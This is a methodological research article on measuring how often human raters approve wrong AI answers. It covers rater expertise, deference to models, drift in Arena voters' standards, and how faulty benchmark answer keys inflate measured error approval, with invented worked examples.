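A better design gives the same answers to lay people, people from a nearby field and specialists. Researchers randomly split each group between the two baselines that allow sources, one timed and one untimed. Everyone gets the same sources and instructions. No rater judges the same answer twice, because someone who had already judged it in three minutes would start the untimed judgment with an opinion.

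The numbers below are invented. Both releases are right 80% of the time, and every group of raters approves 95% of the right answers. Only F, the share of wrong answers that raters approve, varies.

| Raters | F, release 1 | Gap, release 1 | F, release 2 | Gap, release 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people, three minutes | 70% | +10 | 75% | +11 |
| Lay people, no limit | 60% | +8 | 70% | +10 |
| Nearby field, three minutes | 50% | +6 | 65% | +9 |
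| Nearby field, no limit | 20% | 0 | 50% | +6 |
| Specialists, three minutes | 20% | 0 | 30% | +2 |
| Specialists, no limit | 10% | −2 | 10% | −2 |

For release 1, people from a nearby field who have enough time judge as well as hurried specialists. Without a time limit, only lay people approve more answers than are correct. For release 2, people from a nearby field approve half of the wrong answers no matter how long they take, so only specialists can catch most errors.

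A study that used only hurried lay people would barely detect this change, because they already approved most of the wrong answers from release 1. A study that used only specialists without a time limit would not detect it at all. The average of the six gaps rises from about four points to six, but it doesn't show which raters' gaps changed.

Researchers can randomly assign time limits but not expertise. Specialists may also be more careful or more interested in the subject than lay people, so a difference between the groups doesn't prove that knowledge causes it.

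Earlier studies have compared specialists with outsiders, mainly to choose questions. Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) built GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions, and other specialists in the same field tried to answer them. So did skilled people from other fields, who could search the web. The most useful questions were those that specialists answered correctly and outsiders did not.

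*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a related design called sandwiching, which uses tasks where a model does better than typical people but worse than experts. Both designs establish who can answer a question, but the crossed design also has to establish who would approve a wrong answer. Questions chosen because outsiders fail them will probably produce a larger gap among lay people than ordinary questions would.

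### Lay people, crowd workers and specialists

Non-specialists may miss errors that specialists can find. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten domain experts evaluated AI answers about research papers, and five of them worried that plausible but incorrect statements could mislead non-experts. One wrong answer said that two sets of measurements differed by as much as 16%, when the reference range ended at 14%, and nothing in its wording revealed the error.

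The largest difference between lay people and specialists comes from medicine. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 answer 150 questions that patients had posted on a telemedicine site. Four physicians rated the answers, and the researchers classed each one as high or low in accuracy. Then 96 members of the public judged a selection of these answers and some written by doctors, without knowing who had written them. They called 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. If we treat the physicians' labels as the answer key, lay people would approve 91% of an equal mix of high- and low-accuracy AI answers, but only 50% would be correct, a gap of 41 points.

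That figure is probably too high. An answer counted as low in accuracy if most physicians rated it "maybe" or worse, so some of these answers may have been partly right. The physicians may also have been too harsh. When Shekar and colleagues had physicians compare AI and doctors' answers, those who knew the source rated the AI answers less accurate. In a separate group who did not know the source, the accuracy ratings did not differ significantly. Specialists who establish the verified answers should therefore not know which answers came from a model.

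Lay people sometimes accept wrong medical advice less readily. In *But it sounded confident*, 115 people judged chatbot advice on common complaints such as heartburn and rashes. Between 62% and 87% agreed that each piece of accurate advice was accurate, but only 27% agreed with inaccurate advice about chest pain, and 22% with inaccurate advice about a rash. We therefore can't predict F well just from knowing that the raters are lay people, because it also depends on the questions and on how the answers are wrong.

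Raters with more training do not always find more errors. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, beginner, advanced and expert evaluators judged the same 70 ChatGPT answers about medicines. The beginner found factual errors in 46% of them, the advanced evaluator in 33% and the expert in 56%. The expert also found errors in 17% of the answers written by physicians, compared with 6% and 7% for the others, so part of the difference may be that the expert was stricter. Each level gave only one verdict per answer, so the differences may also reflect individual habits.

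The students in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment approved a far larger share of wrong programs than the maintainers in METR's study did. But the tasks, models and time limits also differed, so this comparison doesn't show how much expertise matters.

Crowd workers may also interpret the rating question differently from experts. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) analyses 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowd workers had scored for coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency with the source. The crowd workers gave the four criteria almost interchangeable scores, while the experts distinguished between them. If lay raters of AI answers likewise judge by a general impression of quality, better writing could raise their approval even when the facts are no more accurate.

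An AI judge that reproduces the specialists' ratings might cost less than the specialists, but it will also reproduce their mistakes. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared experts, crowd workers and models on 200 supportive conversations. The models' ratings were closer to the experts' than the crowd workers' were. The study measured agreement and not correctness, because there is no verified answer to how empathic a reply is.

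### Arena Expert

In November 2025 Arena, then called LMArena, introduced a separate ranking for expert prompts. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares it with the general ranking, using data from 1 December 2025. On general prompts, Grok 4.1 led Claude Opus 4.5 by five points, 1465 to 1460. On expert prompts, Opus led by 105 points, 1545 to 1440. On Arena's scale, Opus would therefore win 49% of votes against Grok on general prompts and 65% on expert prompts.

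Arena doesn't test its voters' expertise for this ranking, so the ranking doesn't show that experts judged Grok's answers more critically than ordinary users did. According to LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, a language model reads each prompt and judges whether it reflects expert reasoning, which selects about 5.5% of all prompts. The ranking could therefore include the vote of a student who pastes in a difficult exam question, and it would exclude the vote of a surgeon who asks for a recipe. Arena's help page nevertheless describes the prompts as "created by expert contributors".

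Moving from general to expert prompts thus changes both the questions and the raters. Expert prompts are harder and more often mathematical, and the people who write them probably know more about the subject. Opus may have gained because these voters noticed errors that others would miss. It may also be better at hard questions, in which case lay people might have preferred its answers too. Difficulty seems to matter, because in samples with equal numbers of votes, LMArena found that the top 30 models' ratings spanned 56 points on all prompts, 66 on prompts selected as hard, and 84 on expert prompts. Arena could separate the two explanations by having both lay people and tested specialists judge the same pairs of answers to expert prompts.

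Grok 4 scored 22 points higher on expert prompts than on general ones, whereas Grok 4.1's expert score was 25 points below its general score. Arena's later factuality ranking also put the Grok 4.1 series well below Grok 4. Both results are consistent with Grok 4.1's appeal to ordinary users having grown faster than its accuracy, but neither measures how often people accepted wrong answers.

### Deferring to the model

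Raters may not evaluate an answer at all if they don't know the subject. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, describe a simple strategy in which people answer from their own knowledge when they can and otherwise accept the model's answer. If a person knows the answers to a share k of the questions and the model is right equally often on the rest, the person's accuracy with the model's help is

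k + (1 − k)·C

Accepting a model's answers can make people look like good overseers. In an experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people working alone got 57% of specialised exam questions right, and so did the model when asked directly. People who could talk to the model got 75% right, beating the 66% the model reached with its best prompting method. The questions had four options, so people who knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest would be expected to score 57%. If they accepted the model's answers instead of guessing, they would be expected to score 76%, close to the observed 75%.

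The conversation transcripts also fit this explanation. Recchia and colleagues found that people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they ended up with the wrong one. They did best when they sent no messages. Harder questions may also lead to longer conversations, so this is not proof. A second task used questions about unfamiliar stories, so nobody could have known the answers beforehand. People with the model still did about ten points better than the model alone. They often asked it for quotations and looked them up in the story, so people can do more than defer to the model when they have a text to check.

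Deference becomes less useful as models improve. When the model is right 57% of the time, a person who knows 43% of the answers adds 19 points to its accuracy. At 95%, the same person adds only two, assuming they still know the same share of the answers the model gets wrong. If a later release makes mistakes only on questions this person cannot answer, F reaches 100% and the person adds nothing.

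Recchia and colleagues tested people on subjects where they were unlikely to know the answers. In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They could talk to GPT-3.5, which had answered three of the four correctly beforehand. In the longer version of their paper (2025), Recchia and colleagues report that people got 55% right before talking to the model and 69% afterwards, or 73% if they had first read the model's arguments for both options. They would have got 75% by accepting the model's original answers.

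Each person had one question that the model had originally answered wrongly. They reached the right answer on 72 of these 192 questions, or 38%. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had changed to the right answer during the conversation. In an exploratory analysis, reading arguments for both sides helped on the questions the model had got wrong.

In the second experiment, people had more time and could use the web. A group of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on similar subjects, with GPT-4's answers to help them. They knew that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and its accuracy was 75%. After reading each answer, they spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of points to check, which GPT-4 had written. People with the list got 73% right and those without it 74%, so neither group did better than someone who always accepted GPT-4's answer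 would have done.

When GPT-4 was wrong, people became more confident in its answer after their research. Many said they had found nothing to contradict it. The research was of some use, since they moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones. Better suggestions for what to check might also have worked, because experts judged that only 39% of GPT-4's suggested checks on its wrong answers were likely to help a non-expert. But the experiment suggests that removing the time limit in the crossed design may do little to help lay people who have already seen the model's answer.

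A separate group of ten people did the same research without AI help and also got 73% right on average. Their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and two of the ten did better than all 106 people who had seen the model's answers. The standard deviation was 12 points, compared with 4 to 6 in the groups with AI answers. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but it makes sense that people who mostly accept the same model's answers get similar scores. Researchers therefore have to test raters without AI to find out how much they know.

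### Measuring expertise

Studies often describe expertise by listing credentials. *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (2025), for example, lists the hospitals where its physicians have worked and the universities where they trained. Credentials help with recruiting, but they don't show how often someone can answer the particular questions in a study.

Self-reported experience may be no better. In the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who reported medical, legal or constructed-language experience did not assign significantly higher probabilities to the right answers. But the analysis tested each kind of experience across all the questions, so it could have missed a benefit of medical experience that was limited to surgery questions.

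Bowman and colleagues found two unexpectedly skilled people among the ten they hired through one company, in two groups of five. In the group that answered exam questions, one person scored 84% unaided while the other four averaged 57%. In the group that answered reading questions, one scored 89% and the others averaged 49%. The researchers concluded that the two were probably unusually good at trivia and speed-reading, respectively, and excluded them because the design required people who lacked the model's knowledge or skills. The researchers could not have told these two apart from the other eight by their job.

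A better measure is each rater's unaided score on questions similar to the study's. The test questions should match the verified answer set in subject and difficulty but not come from it. If the test is multiple-choice, the score should be corrected for guessing with (s − g)/(1 − g), where s is the share of questions answered correctly and g is the share expected from guessing. A score of 55% on two-option questions then corresponds to knowing 10% of the answers, and 57% on four-option questions to knowing 43%.

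Short tests are imprecise. For someone who scores 70%, the 95% interval is about ±14 points with 40 questions and ±9 points with 100. High scores on a short test are partly luck, so researchers should confirm each rater's level with a second set of questions. They should also set the levels before seeing any ratings, so that they can't move raters between groups until the gap looks the way they expected. Plotting F against the unaided scores would show where approval starts to exceed correctness, regardless of where the groups are divided.

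### Replacing raters who leave

The raters on a panel can change during a single experiment. In the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, three of the 70 people planned for the first wave dropped out. The researchers also let participants pass the task to someone else, and at least one did, so an unchanged account name does not guarantee the same rater.

Changes in who rates the answers can be mistaken for changes in the answers themselves. Suppose ten careful raters approve 20% of wrong answers and ten lenient raters approve 60%, so F averages 40%. If five lenient raters replace five of the careful ones, F rises to 50% for the same answers.

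To prevent this, researchers can replace each person with someone in the same range of unaided scores. They should define the range by fixed scores rather than by rank, because the top third of a weaker pool may know less than the top third of the original one. Before a newcomer's ratings count, the newcomer should judge some answers the existing raters have already judged. This would reveal whether the newcomer approves answers more or less readily than they do, which can differ even between people with the same knowledge.

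Researchers should also retest the raters who stay on the panel. A lay person who has judged hundreds of answers about surgery, with sources available, may no longer be a lay person on that subject. Raters' standards can also change even if their knowledge doesn't, so researchers need to check standards separately. If a study reports F both for the whole panel and for the raters who took part in both rounds, readers can see how much of a change in F came from replacing raters.

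### When models surpass the specialists

Specialists already miss many errors in AI output. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. Some of the assessments contained planted errors. The experts objected to 44% of the errors and 10% of the correct assessments. If everything they did not object to counts as approved, they approved 56% of the errors (F) and 90% of the correct assessments (T).

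In some tasks, models and specialists find different errors. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared them on research papers about microbes and cancer. GPT-5 found three errors in the presentation of results that the human evaluator had missed, but only one of the four that the evaluator had found. A grader using an answer key based on that evaluator alone would have marked GPT-5's three discoveries as mistakes.

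When a model knows more than the specialists, their judgment can no longer serve as the answer key. If specialists both write the key and rate the answers, the measured gap between their approval and correctness will be close to zero even when they are wrong, because the key and the ratings will contain the same mistakes. The key has to come from a stronger source, such as a proof that a computer can check, a physical measurement or a long investigation by several people. Specialists can then take part as ordinary raters. If they approve most of the wrong answers even without a time limit, the crossed design will show that no available level of expertise is enough to catch those errors.

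Without such a key, researchers can still compare groups. Correctness is the same for everyone rating the same answers, so the difference between two groups' gaps equals the difference between their approval rates. If lay people approve 85% of a release's answers and specialists approve 70%, the lay gap is 15 points higher, whatever the correctness rate. But if a later release's answers mislead both groups equally, their approval rates will converge, and the difference will shrink to zero even though both groups' judgments have become unreliable.

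## Do raters become stricter over time?

The same panel members may judge differently a year later. The best evidence comes from Arena, where the public has compared the same unchanged models month after month. Chen, Zheng and Zhu found in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* that these voters became steadily harder to please.

### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

An Arena voter reads two anonymous answers and can choose either one, call a tie, or vote that "both are bad". Chen and colleagues analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of unchanging models. Each model was either a dated snapshot, such as gpt-4-0314, or had fixed, published weights. They compared votes on the same pair at different dates, so new models joining the site could not by themselves change the result.

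For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The average share was 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Voters' choices between the two answers changed much less. In 2024, which supplied 92% of the votes, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. Among votes that picked one answer over the other, the stronger model's share showed no trend over the same months (0.00 points a month, standard error 0.13). If voters had simply become careless, that share would have moved towards 50%. The share fell by up to nine points during 2023, but that year had few votes, and they covered a small set of early models.

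Raters became stricter, but the raw totals don't show this because better answers roughly offset the harsher ratings. "Both are bad" made up 19.4% of all Arena votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, even though a typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against a typical one from May 2023.

### Prompts, models and the website

A fixed model still receives new questions every month, and harder questions would lead to more bad answers. The voting log contains no text, so Chen and colleagues used its labels for language, code, mathematics and seven kinds of difficulty. Controlling for these lowered the rise only from 1.71 to 1.63 points a month. On easy English prompts without follow-up questions, the rise was 1.30 points a month.

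These labels are coarse, and requests could have become harder in ways they don't capture. Prompts marked in the log as frequently repeated come closest to holding the question constant. The estimate for those prompts is 1.61 with a standard error of 0.96, which is too imprecise to rule out zero.

Developers can also change how they run a fixed model, for example by giving it new hidden instructions, which would often change the length of its answers. The rise was 1.16 points a month on pairs of models whose answers stayed about the same length. It also persisted in the periods between changes to Arena's voting page, at 1.03 to 2.61 points a month, depending on how finely the researchers divided those periods.

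### Returning voters and newcomers

The voters also changed over time, and later voters might have been more critical. To test this, Chen and colleagues followed individual voters using identifiers that Arena's operators had derived from network addresses. Among 24,508 identifiers seen over at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes within the same identifier rose by 1.90 points a month. In the strictest test, which compared the same identifier's votes on the same two models more than a month apart, the share rose by 2.30 points, based on 11,642 votes.

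A network address is not a person, however. A household or university may share one, so some of these comparisons may involve different people.

Later newcomers were also stricter than earlier ones. Among each identifier's first recorded votes, the share of "both are bad" on the same pair rose by 1.25 percentage points per month. These voters may have raised their standards by using AI elsewhere. But an experienced voter with a new address also looks like a newcomer, and experienced voters were stricter. In the same month, votes from identifiers with at least ten earlier votes were 2.56 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad".

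The change seems to have been gradual. Seeing a stronger model in one comparison did not make a voter's next verdict harsher. Chen and colleagues suggest that people judge an answer against all the AI they have experienced, so an unchanged model looks worse as others improve. The data fit this explanation but cannot confirm it. The average quality of Arena's models rose at an almost constant rate, so anything else that changed steadily over those months would fit the data equally well.

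### A higher threshold or closer scrutiny

The researchers describe a verdict with a simple model. A voter perceives the two answers as having qualities q_a and q_b and accepts an answer only if its quality reaches a threshold, r. The voter rejects both if

max(q_a, q_b) < r

and otherwise prefers the better one.

Suppose a voter perceives the quality of two answers as 6 and 5 and has a threshold of 5.5. The voter chooses the first answer. If the threshold rises to 6.5, the voter rejects both. The voter would also reject both if the threshold stayed at 5.5 and closer reading revealed a flaw that lowered the first answer's perceived quality to 5.4. The vote is the same in both cases, so Arena's data cannot show whether voters raised their standards or noticed more flaws.

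Checking which answers are correct would help to distinguish a higher threshold from closer scrutiny. A higher threshold raises the criterion, c, and lowers both T and F, while closer scrutiny raises sensitivity, d′, and should mainly lower F. The Arena study has no correctness labels, so we can't tell whether its voters were rejecting more errors or more good answers. They may also have rejected accurate answers for being dull or unhelpful.

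### After August 2024

The study's data end in August 2024, and later figures are harder to interpret. AI Engineer's *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (2026) covers a talk by Arena's Peter Gostev on contests between the top 25 models. The share of "both are bad" votes fell from about 17–20% before reasoning models appeared to about 12% after OpenAI's o1 and about 9% in the most recent period. The models and prompts changed over time, so raters' standards may have stopped rising, or the models may have improved faster than standards rose. Gostev thinks users' expectations have continued to shift.

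With *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, LMArena released 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025, including the text of the answers. Researchers could use these to extend the original analysis, but they would have to account for a new interface, launched in May 2025, that lets people continue after voting and passes the winning answer to the next two models as context. About 70% of votes are the first in a session, and these are the most comparable with the older data.

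### How stricter raters distort the gap

If raters become stricter between two releases, a real rise in approval looks smaller than it was, or disappears. In this invented example, raters judge release 1 in the first year. In the second year, they judge release 2 and judge release 1's stored answers again.

| | Release 1, year 1 | Release 2, year 2 | Release 1 again, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness rate, C | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
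| True approval rate, T | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False approval rate, F | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Approval rate, A | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Gap, G | +0.10 | −0.02 | −0.04 |

By the second year's standard, approval rose from 56% to 68%, slightly more than the ten-point rise in correctness, and raters accepted release 2's wrong answers twice as often as release 1's. Without the last column, approval would seem to have fallen by two points and F to have stayed at 40%.

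Between the two years, the raters became slightly better at telling right from wrong in the stored answers from release 1 (d′ rose from 1.53 to 1.68) and much less willing to approve them (c rose from −0.51 to 0).

Comparing both releases within one round is safer than measuring the drift on old answers and adding it back to the new result, because that correction assumes the drift was equally large for both releases. If raters had only become better at catching errors and F had fallen by 20 points, approval would have dropped by eight points for a release that is 60% correct but by six points for one that is 70% correct.

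### Correcting with old models and stored answers

Chen and colleagues tested a similar correction on 18 frequently judged, unchanged models. For each model, they estimated the monthly changes in "both are bad" votes from pairs that did not include it, then subtracted those changes from the model's own results. The correction reduced the average rise in these votes from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. The number of models that appeared to be getting significantly worse fell from 17 to three.

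The correction removes anything that affects all models alike, including harder prompts, so its success does not prove that the voters caused the drift. The researchers recommend a stricter reference that keeps both the question and the answer fixed. An *anchor item* is a question or stored answer that researchers keep unchanged and have raters judge again in every round. LMArena uses "anchoring" to mean fixing its rating scale to one old model, which does not correct for changes in how readily voters reject both answers.

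In another study, raters seem to have become more lenient. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 scientists to rate research ideas in two rounds, usually a few weeks apart. One human-written idea appeared in both rounds without the scientists' knowledge. Its average score rose by 0.44 points out of 10, though the 95% interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01. For the second round, the researchers selected AI-written ideas to suit the scientists' earlier ratings, and these scored 0.29 points higher than the AI-written ideas in the first round. After subtracting each scientist's change on the repeated idea, the researchers found a drop of 0.16 points instead.

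Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvement disappeared, but the corrected interval, from −0.77 to 0.45, still includes the original gain of 0.29. With only one repeated idea per person, the correction added a lot of noise. If F is near 40% and each stored wrong answer gets one rating per round, measuring a change in F to within ±5 points would take about 740 answers with independent ratings. About 490 would be enough if two ratings of the same answer have a correlation of one third, as in Miller's example.

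The choice of stored answers can make raters' standards seem to change when they haven't. Exam companies have long had scorers mark old scripts again, a practice called trend scoring. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, show that scorers can appear stricter, more lenient or unchanged depending only on the mix of old scores among the selected scripts. Suppose every answer has a 70% chance of approval each time someone judges it. If researchers store only the answers that raters approved the first time, the approval rate will fall from 100% to about 70% in the next round, even though the raters are no stricter.

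Researchers can avoid this by sampling stored answers at random from the correct and incorrect ones, regardless of the earlier verdicts. If they have already selected answers by verdict, Donoghue and Sgammato recommend using a second set of scores from the original round. For example, if researchers selected answers that the first rater approved, they should compare the new verdicts with the second rater's original verdicts on those answers.

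As in the crossed design, no rater should judge the same answer twice. Stored answers should be mixed in with the new ones, unlabelled. Raters may still recognise an old model's style and judge its answers more harshly because they look dated. Using stored answers from several releases would show whether this happens to the oldest ones.

The instructions have to stay fixed too. In *Automated and Human Scoring in TIMSS*, Bookbinder, Tyack and colleagues (2024) require the scoring guide for a repeated question to stay the same between rounds of TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science. Drift in professional scoring can be small. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that essay scorers became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others, with a total effect of less than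 one point on scales spanning 432 to 582 points. Each Arena voter decides what "bad" means on the voting button, so voters' standards may drift more than those of raters who follow a written guide.

### Fatigue and inattention

Raters can also change within a single session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines people who each labelled 200 images. Average accuracy was 94.9%, but 18 people's accuracy fell by more than ten points from the first half to the second. Some failed attention checks and seem to have been answering at random, while others passed the checks and declined gradually. If raters always judged the newest release last, their fatigue would look like a change in the answers, so each session should mix releases in random order.

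Shuffling items within a session cannot correct for changes in a rater's strictness between sessions. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked whether rhetorical contrasts in research papers were annoying. One annotator's rate rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day, but was flat within each batch. On eighty hidden repeats, that annotator changed two labels to "annoying" and none the other way, which is too few to distinguish from chance.

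The share of inattentive raters may also vary from round to round. *RSI Arena* (2026) counted a vote only if the voter had had time to read both answers, and it excluded all votes from browsers whose votes mostly failed this check. It kept 1,291 of 1,685 votes (77%) in its first arena and 1,319 of 1,444 (91%) in its second. People who don't read the answers approve right and wrong ones at the same rate, so a larger share of them would bring T and F closer together. Researchers should apply the same attention checks in every round and report how many votes they exclude.

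### Familiarity with AI writing

People who often use AI become good at recognising its style. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) had people label 300 articles as human- or AI-written, and the majority verdict of five frequent users was wrong on only one. That skill does not necessarily lower F, because familiarity might make raters either less impressed by fluent prose or more trusting of a style they associate with useful answers.

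LMArena found that the influence of style on votes was fairly stable over time, so there is no sign that its voters were learning to ignore presentation. Researchers could study the effect of familiarity with AI directly by recording how often raters use it and comparing how frequent and occasional users rate the same stored answers.

### Raters who use AI

Some raters may ask a chatbot for the verdict. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that 34% of participants on Prolific, a site that recruits people for studies, said they used language models for open-ended questions. The figure may be lower for yes-or-no verdicts, which take less effort to write, but raters are probably more tempted to use a chatbot when an answer is hard to check. A rater who relies on a chatbot may judge differently whenever its developer updates it. Approval could rise because the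 chatbot makes the same mistakes as the model under test, or fall because it catches errors the rater would have missed.

Some studies openly replace human raters with an AI judge. For these, *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes a fixed set of items with fixed human labels. If the AI judge's scores on that set change, the judge must have changed, since the items have not. With human raters, researchers can use stored answers to detect a change in verdicts in the same way, but not to determine whether the raters became stricter, got tired or started using a chatbot. To distinguish these causes, they would need other evidence, such as response times or a group of raters who work under supervision without access to AI.

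## How can a set of verified answers stay useful as models improve?

All the rates described so far depend on knowing which answers are right, so the people who build a verified answer set must establish each answer with near certainty. But raters must not be able to do the same at a glance, or they would reject every wrong answer and F would be zero for every release. These requirements conflict because answers that are easy to verify are usually easy for raters to check too. The models must also keep getting some questions wrong, or raters will have no wrong answers to judge.

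Builders can meet both requirements if they have something that raters lack, such as expertise, more time or a hidden set of tests. GPQA relies on expertise. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from other fields answered only 34% of GPQA's questions correctly after an average of more than 30 minutes with web access, when guessing would give 25%. Specialists in the right field managed 65%, which means they disagreed with the answer key on about a third of the questions.

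### Ways of establishing the answer

Programming sets use hidden tests. Once someone has written the tests, a computer can score thousands of programs with little extra effort, but it will miss any fault that the tests don't cover. The wrong programs that pass are likely to be those with the least obvious faults. Weak tests therefore count some of the most convincing errors as right answers, which can make F look lower than it is.

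In mathematics, a proof checker can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language. Writing such a proof can take a lot of work, and someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original question. The checker also doesn't verify the ordinary-language explanation that a rater would read. A model can reach a true conclusion by a bad argument, so researchers have to tell raters whether they are judging the conclusion or the argument.

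When a question is about a source document, anyone with enough time can establish the answer, as in the reading task that Wen and colleagues used. This is slow because several people have to read the whole text. Ambiguous questions are the main weakness, since careful readers may reach different answers that the text supports equally well.

When no test or document settles a question, builders rely on agreement between experts who have no time limit. One of GPQA's creators wrote on an NYU website that the dataset cost about $120,000, or roughly two hours of paid work per question at almost $100 an hour. At that rate, the 7,700 questions needed to measure F to within ±5 points at 95% correctness would cost around $1.5 million. Experts who agree can also be wrong, because they may share a misconception or choose the key's answer for a wrong reason.

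Builders can also plant errors in answers they know to be right. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides five datasets of solutions in which experts have marked the flaws. One uses 191 of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a set on which specialists agreed and most outsiders failed. GPT-4 drafted a step-by-step version of each correct solution from the original explanation. Experts rewrote or revised 45 of the drafts and were confident that 143 had no problems and that the other three added no new errors. Each question also has a flawed solution that argues for a wrong answer, with errors meant to be subtle enough to deceive a non-expert. This work is slow, with clinicians taking a median of 29 minutes per question on the medical material.

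Planted errors guarantee a supply of wrong answers however good the models become, and they make good anchor items because researchers know what is wrong with each one. But F for planted errors depends on the skill of whoever planted them. Researchers can use it to detect changes in raters, but not to tell whether a new release's own mistakes have become more convincing.

An answer with a planted error may also be better overall than the answer it is paired with. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a set that pairs a very short answer, marked as the better one, with a detailed answer containing a planted flaw. The short answer may leave out so much that the flawed one is still more useful. This is another reason to collect verdicts instead of preference votes.

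### How many answer keys are wrong?

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) rechecked samples from 15 older benchmarks that leading models had almost mastered. They gave each question to several models and inspected it if at least one model's answer differed from the key. They corrected wrong keys and removed badly written questions to produce "platinum" benchmarks, on which a perfect model should score 100%.

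In most of the 15 sets, more than half of the models' apparent failures came from faulty questions or answer keys. The share of flawed questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, is 5% in the paper's introduction, but 27 out of a sample of 300, or 9%, in its table. Up to 30% of reading questions had problems. Many had more acceptable answers than the key listed. A worker had made one answerable question unanswerable by changing "is" to "isn't", producing "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?"

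These counts are lower bounds, since the method misses any faulty question on which every model agrees with the answer key. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* finds that mistakes in GSM8K and other sets also carry over into later benchmarks built from them, where they are sometimes repeated across many generated variants.

Harder questions tend to have less reliable answer keys. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of 2,500 difficult questions in many subjects, called HLE, collected from specialists. Reviewers did not have to fully verify a question's explanation if that would take more than five minutes. An audit by FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, found that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers were incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology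 answers are wrong*. When Phan and colleagues later ran their own checks, experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers, and with about 18% in a check focused on biology, chemistry and health.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, then reviewed the whole set. They confirmed 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many repairs concerned only the explanation, so not every repair means the answer key was wrong. About a quarter of the questions seem to have had their wording or answer changed, since GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38 points on those questions and by ten points on the full set. Zhai and colleagues used leading models' answers as part of their evidence, so they may have missed errors that the models share with the key, although experts made the final decisions.

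Even a set built by professional mathematicians can have many errors. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard problems from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Earlier estimates put its error rate at 7–10%, according to Value The Markets' *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors*. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12 more, 42% in total, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026).

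Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* also reports that scores rose but the models' rankings stayed broadly similar. Many wrong answer keys can leave a ranking unchanged if they lower every model's score by about the same amount. F is much more sensitive to these errors because it is calculated only from answers marked wrong, which include right answers when the key is faulty.

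### How faulty keys inflate F

Suppose a set has 1,000 questions and 50 wrong keys. Raters approve 90% of answers that are truly right and 40% of those that are truly wrong, for both an earlier and a later release. If no model happens to repeat a key's mistake, the expected results are:

| | Earlier release | Later release |
|---|---|---|
| True correctness rate | 70% | 97% |
| Truly wrong answers | 300 | 30 |
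| Right answers marked wrong | 35 | 48.5 |
| All answers marked wrong | 335 | 78.5 |
| Of these, approved by raters | 151.5 | 55.7 |
| Measured F | 45% | 71% |
| True F | 40% | 40% |

Most of the later release's "wrong" answers are right, and raters approve them for good reason. The study would report that the share of wrong answers fooling raters had risen by 26 points, when nothing about the wrong answers or the raters had changed. If e is the share of faulty keys, the general formula is

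measured F = [(1 − C)·F + e·C·T] / [(1 − C) + e·C]

As C approaches 100%, measured F approaches T. So if models keep improving, any set with even a few faulty keys will eventually produce this false trend.

The gap, G, is less affected. Faulty answer keys inflate it by 3.5 points for the earlier release and about five points for the later one, so the measured change in the gap is wrong by less than two points.

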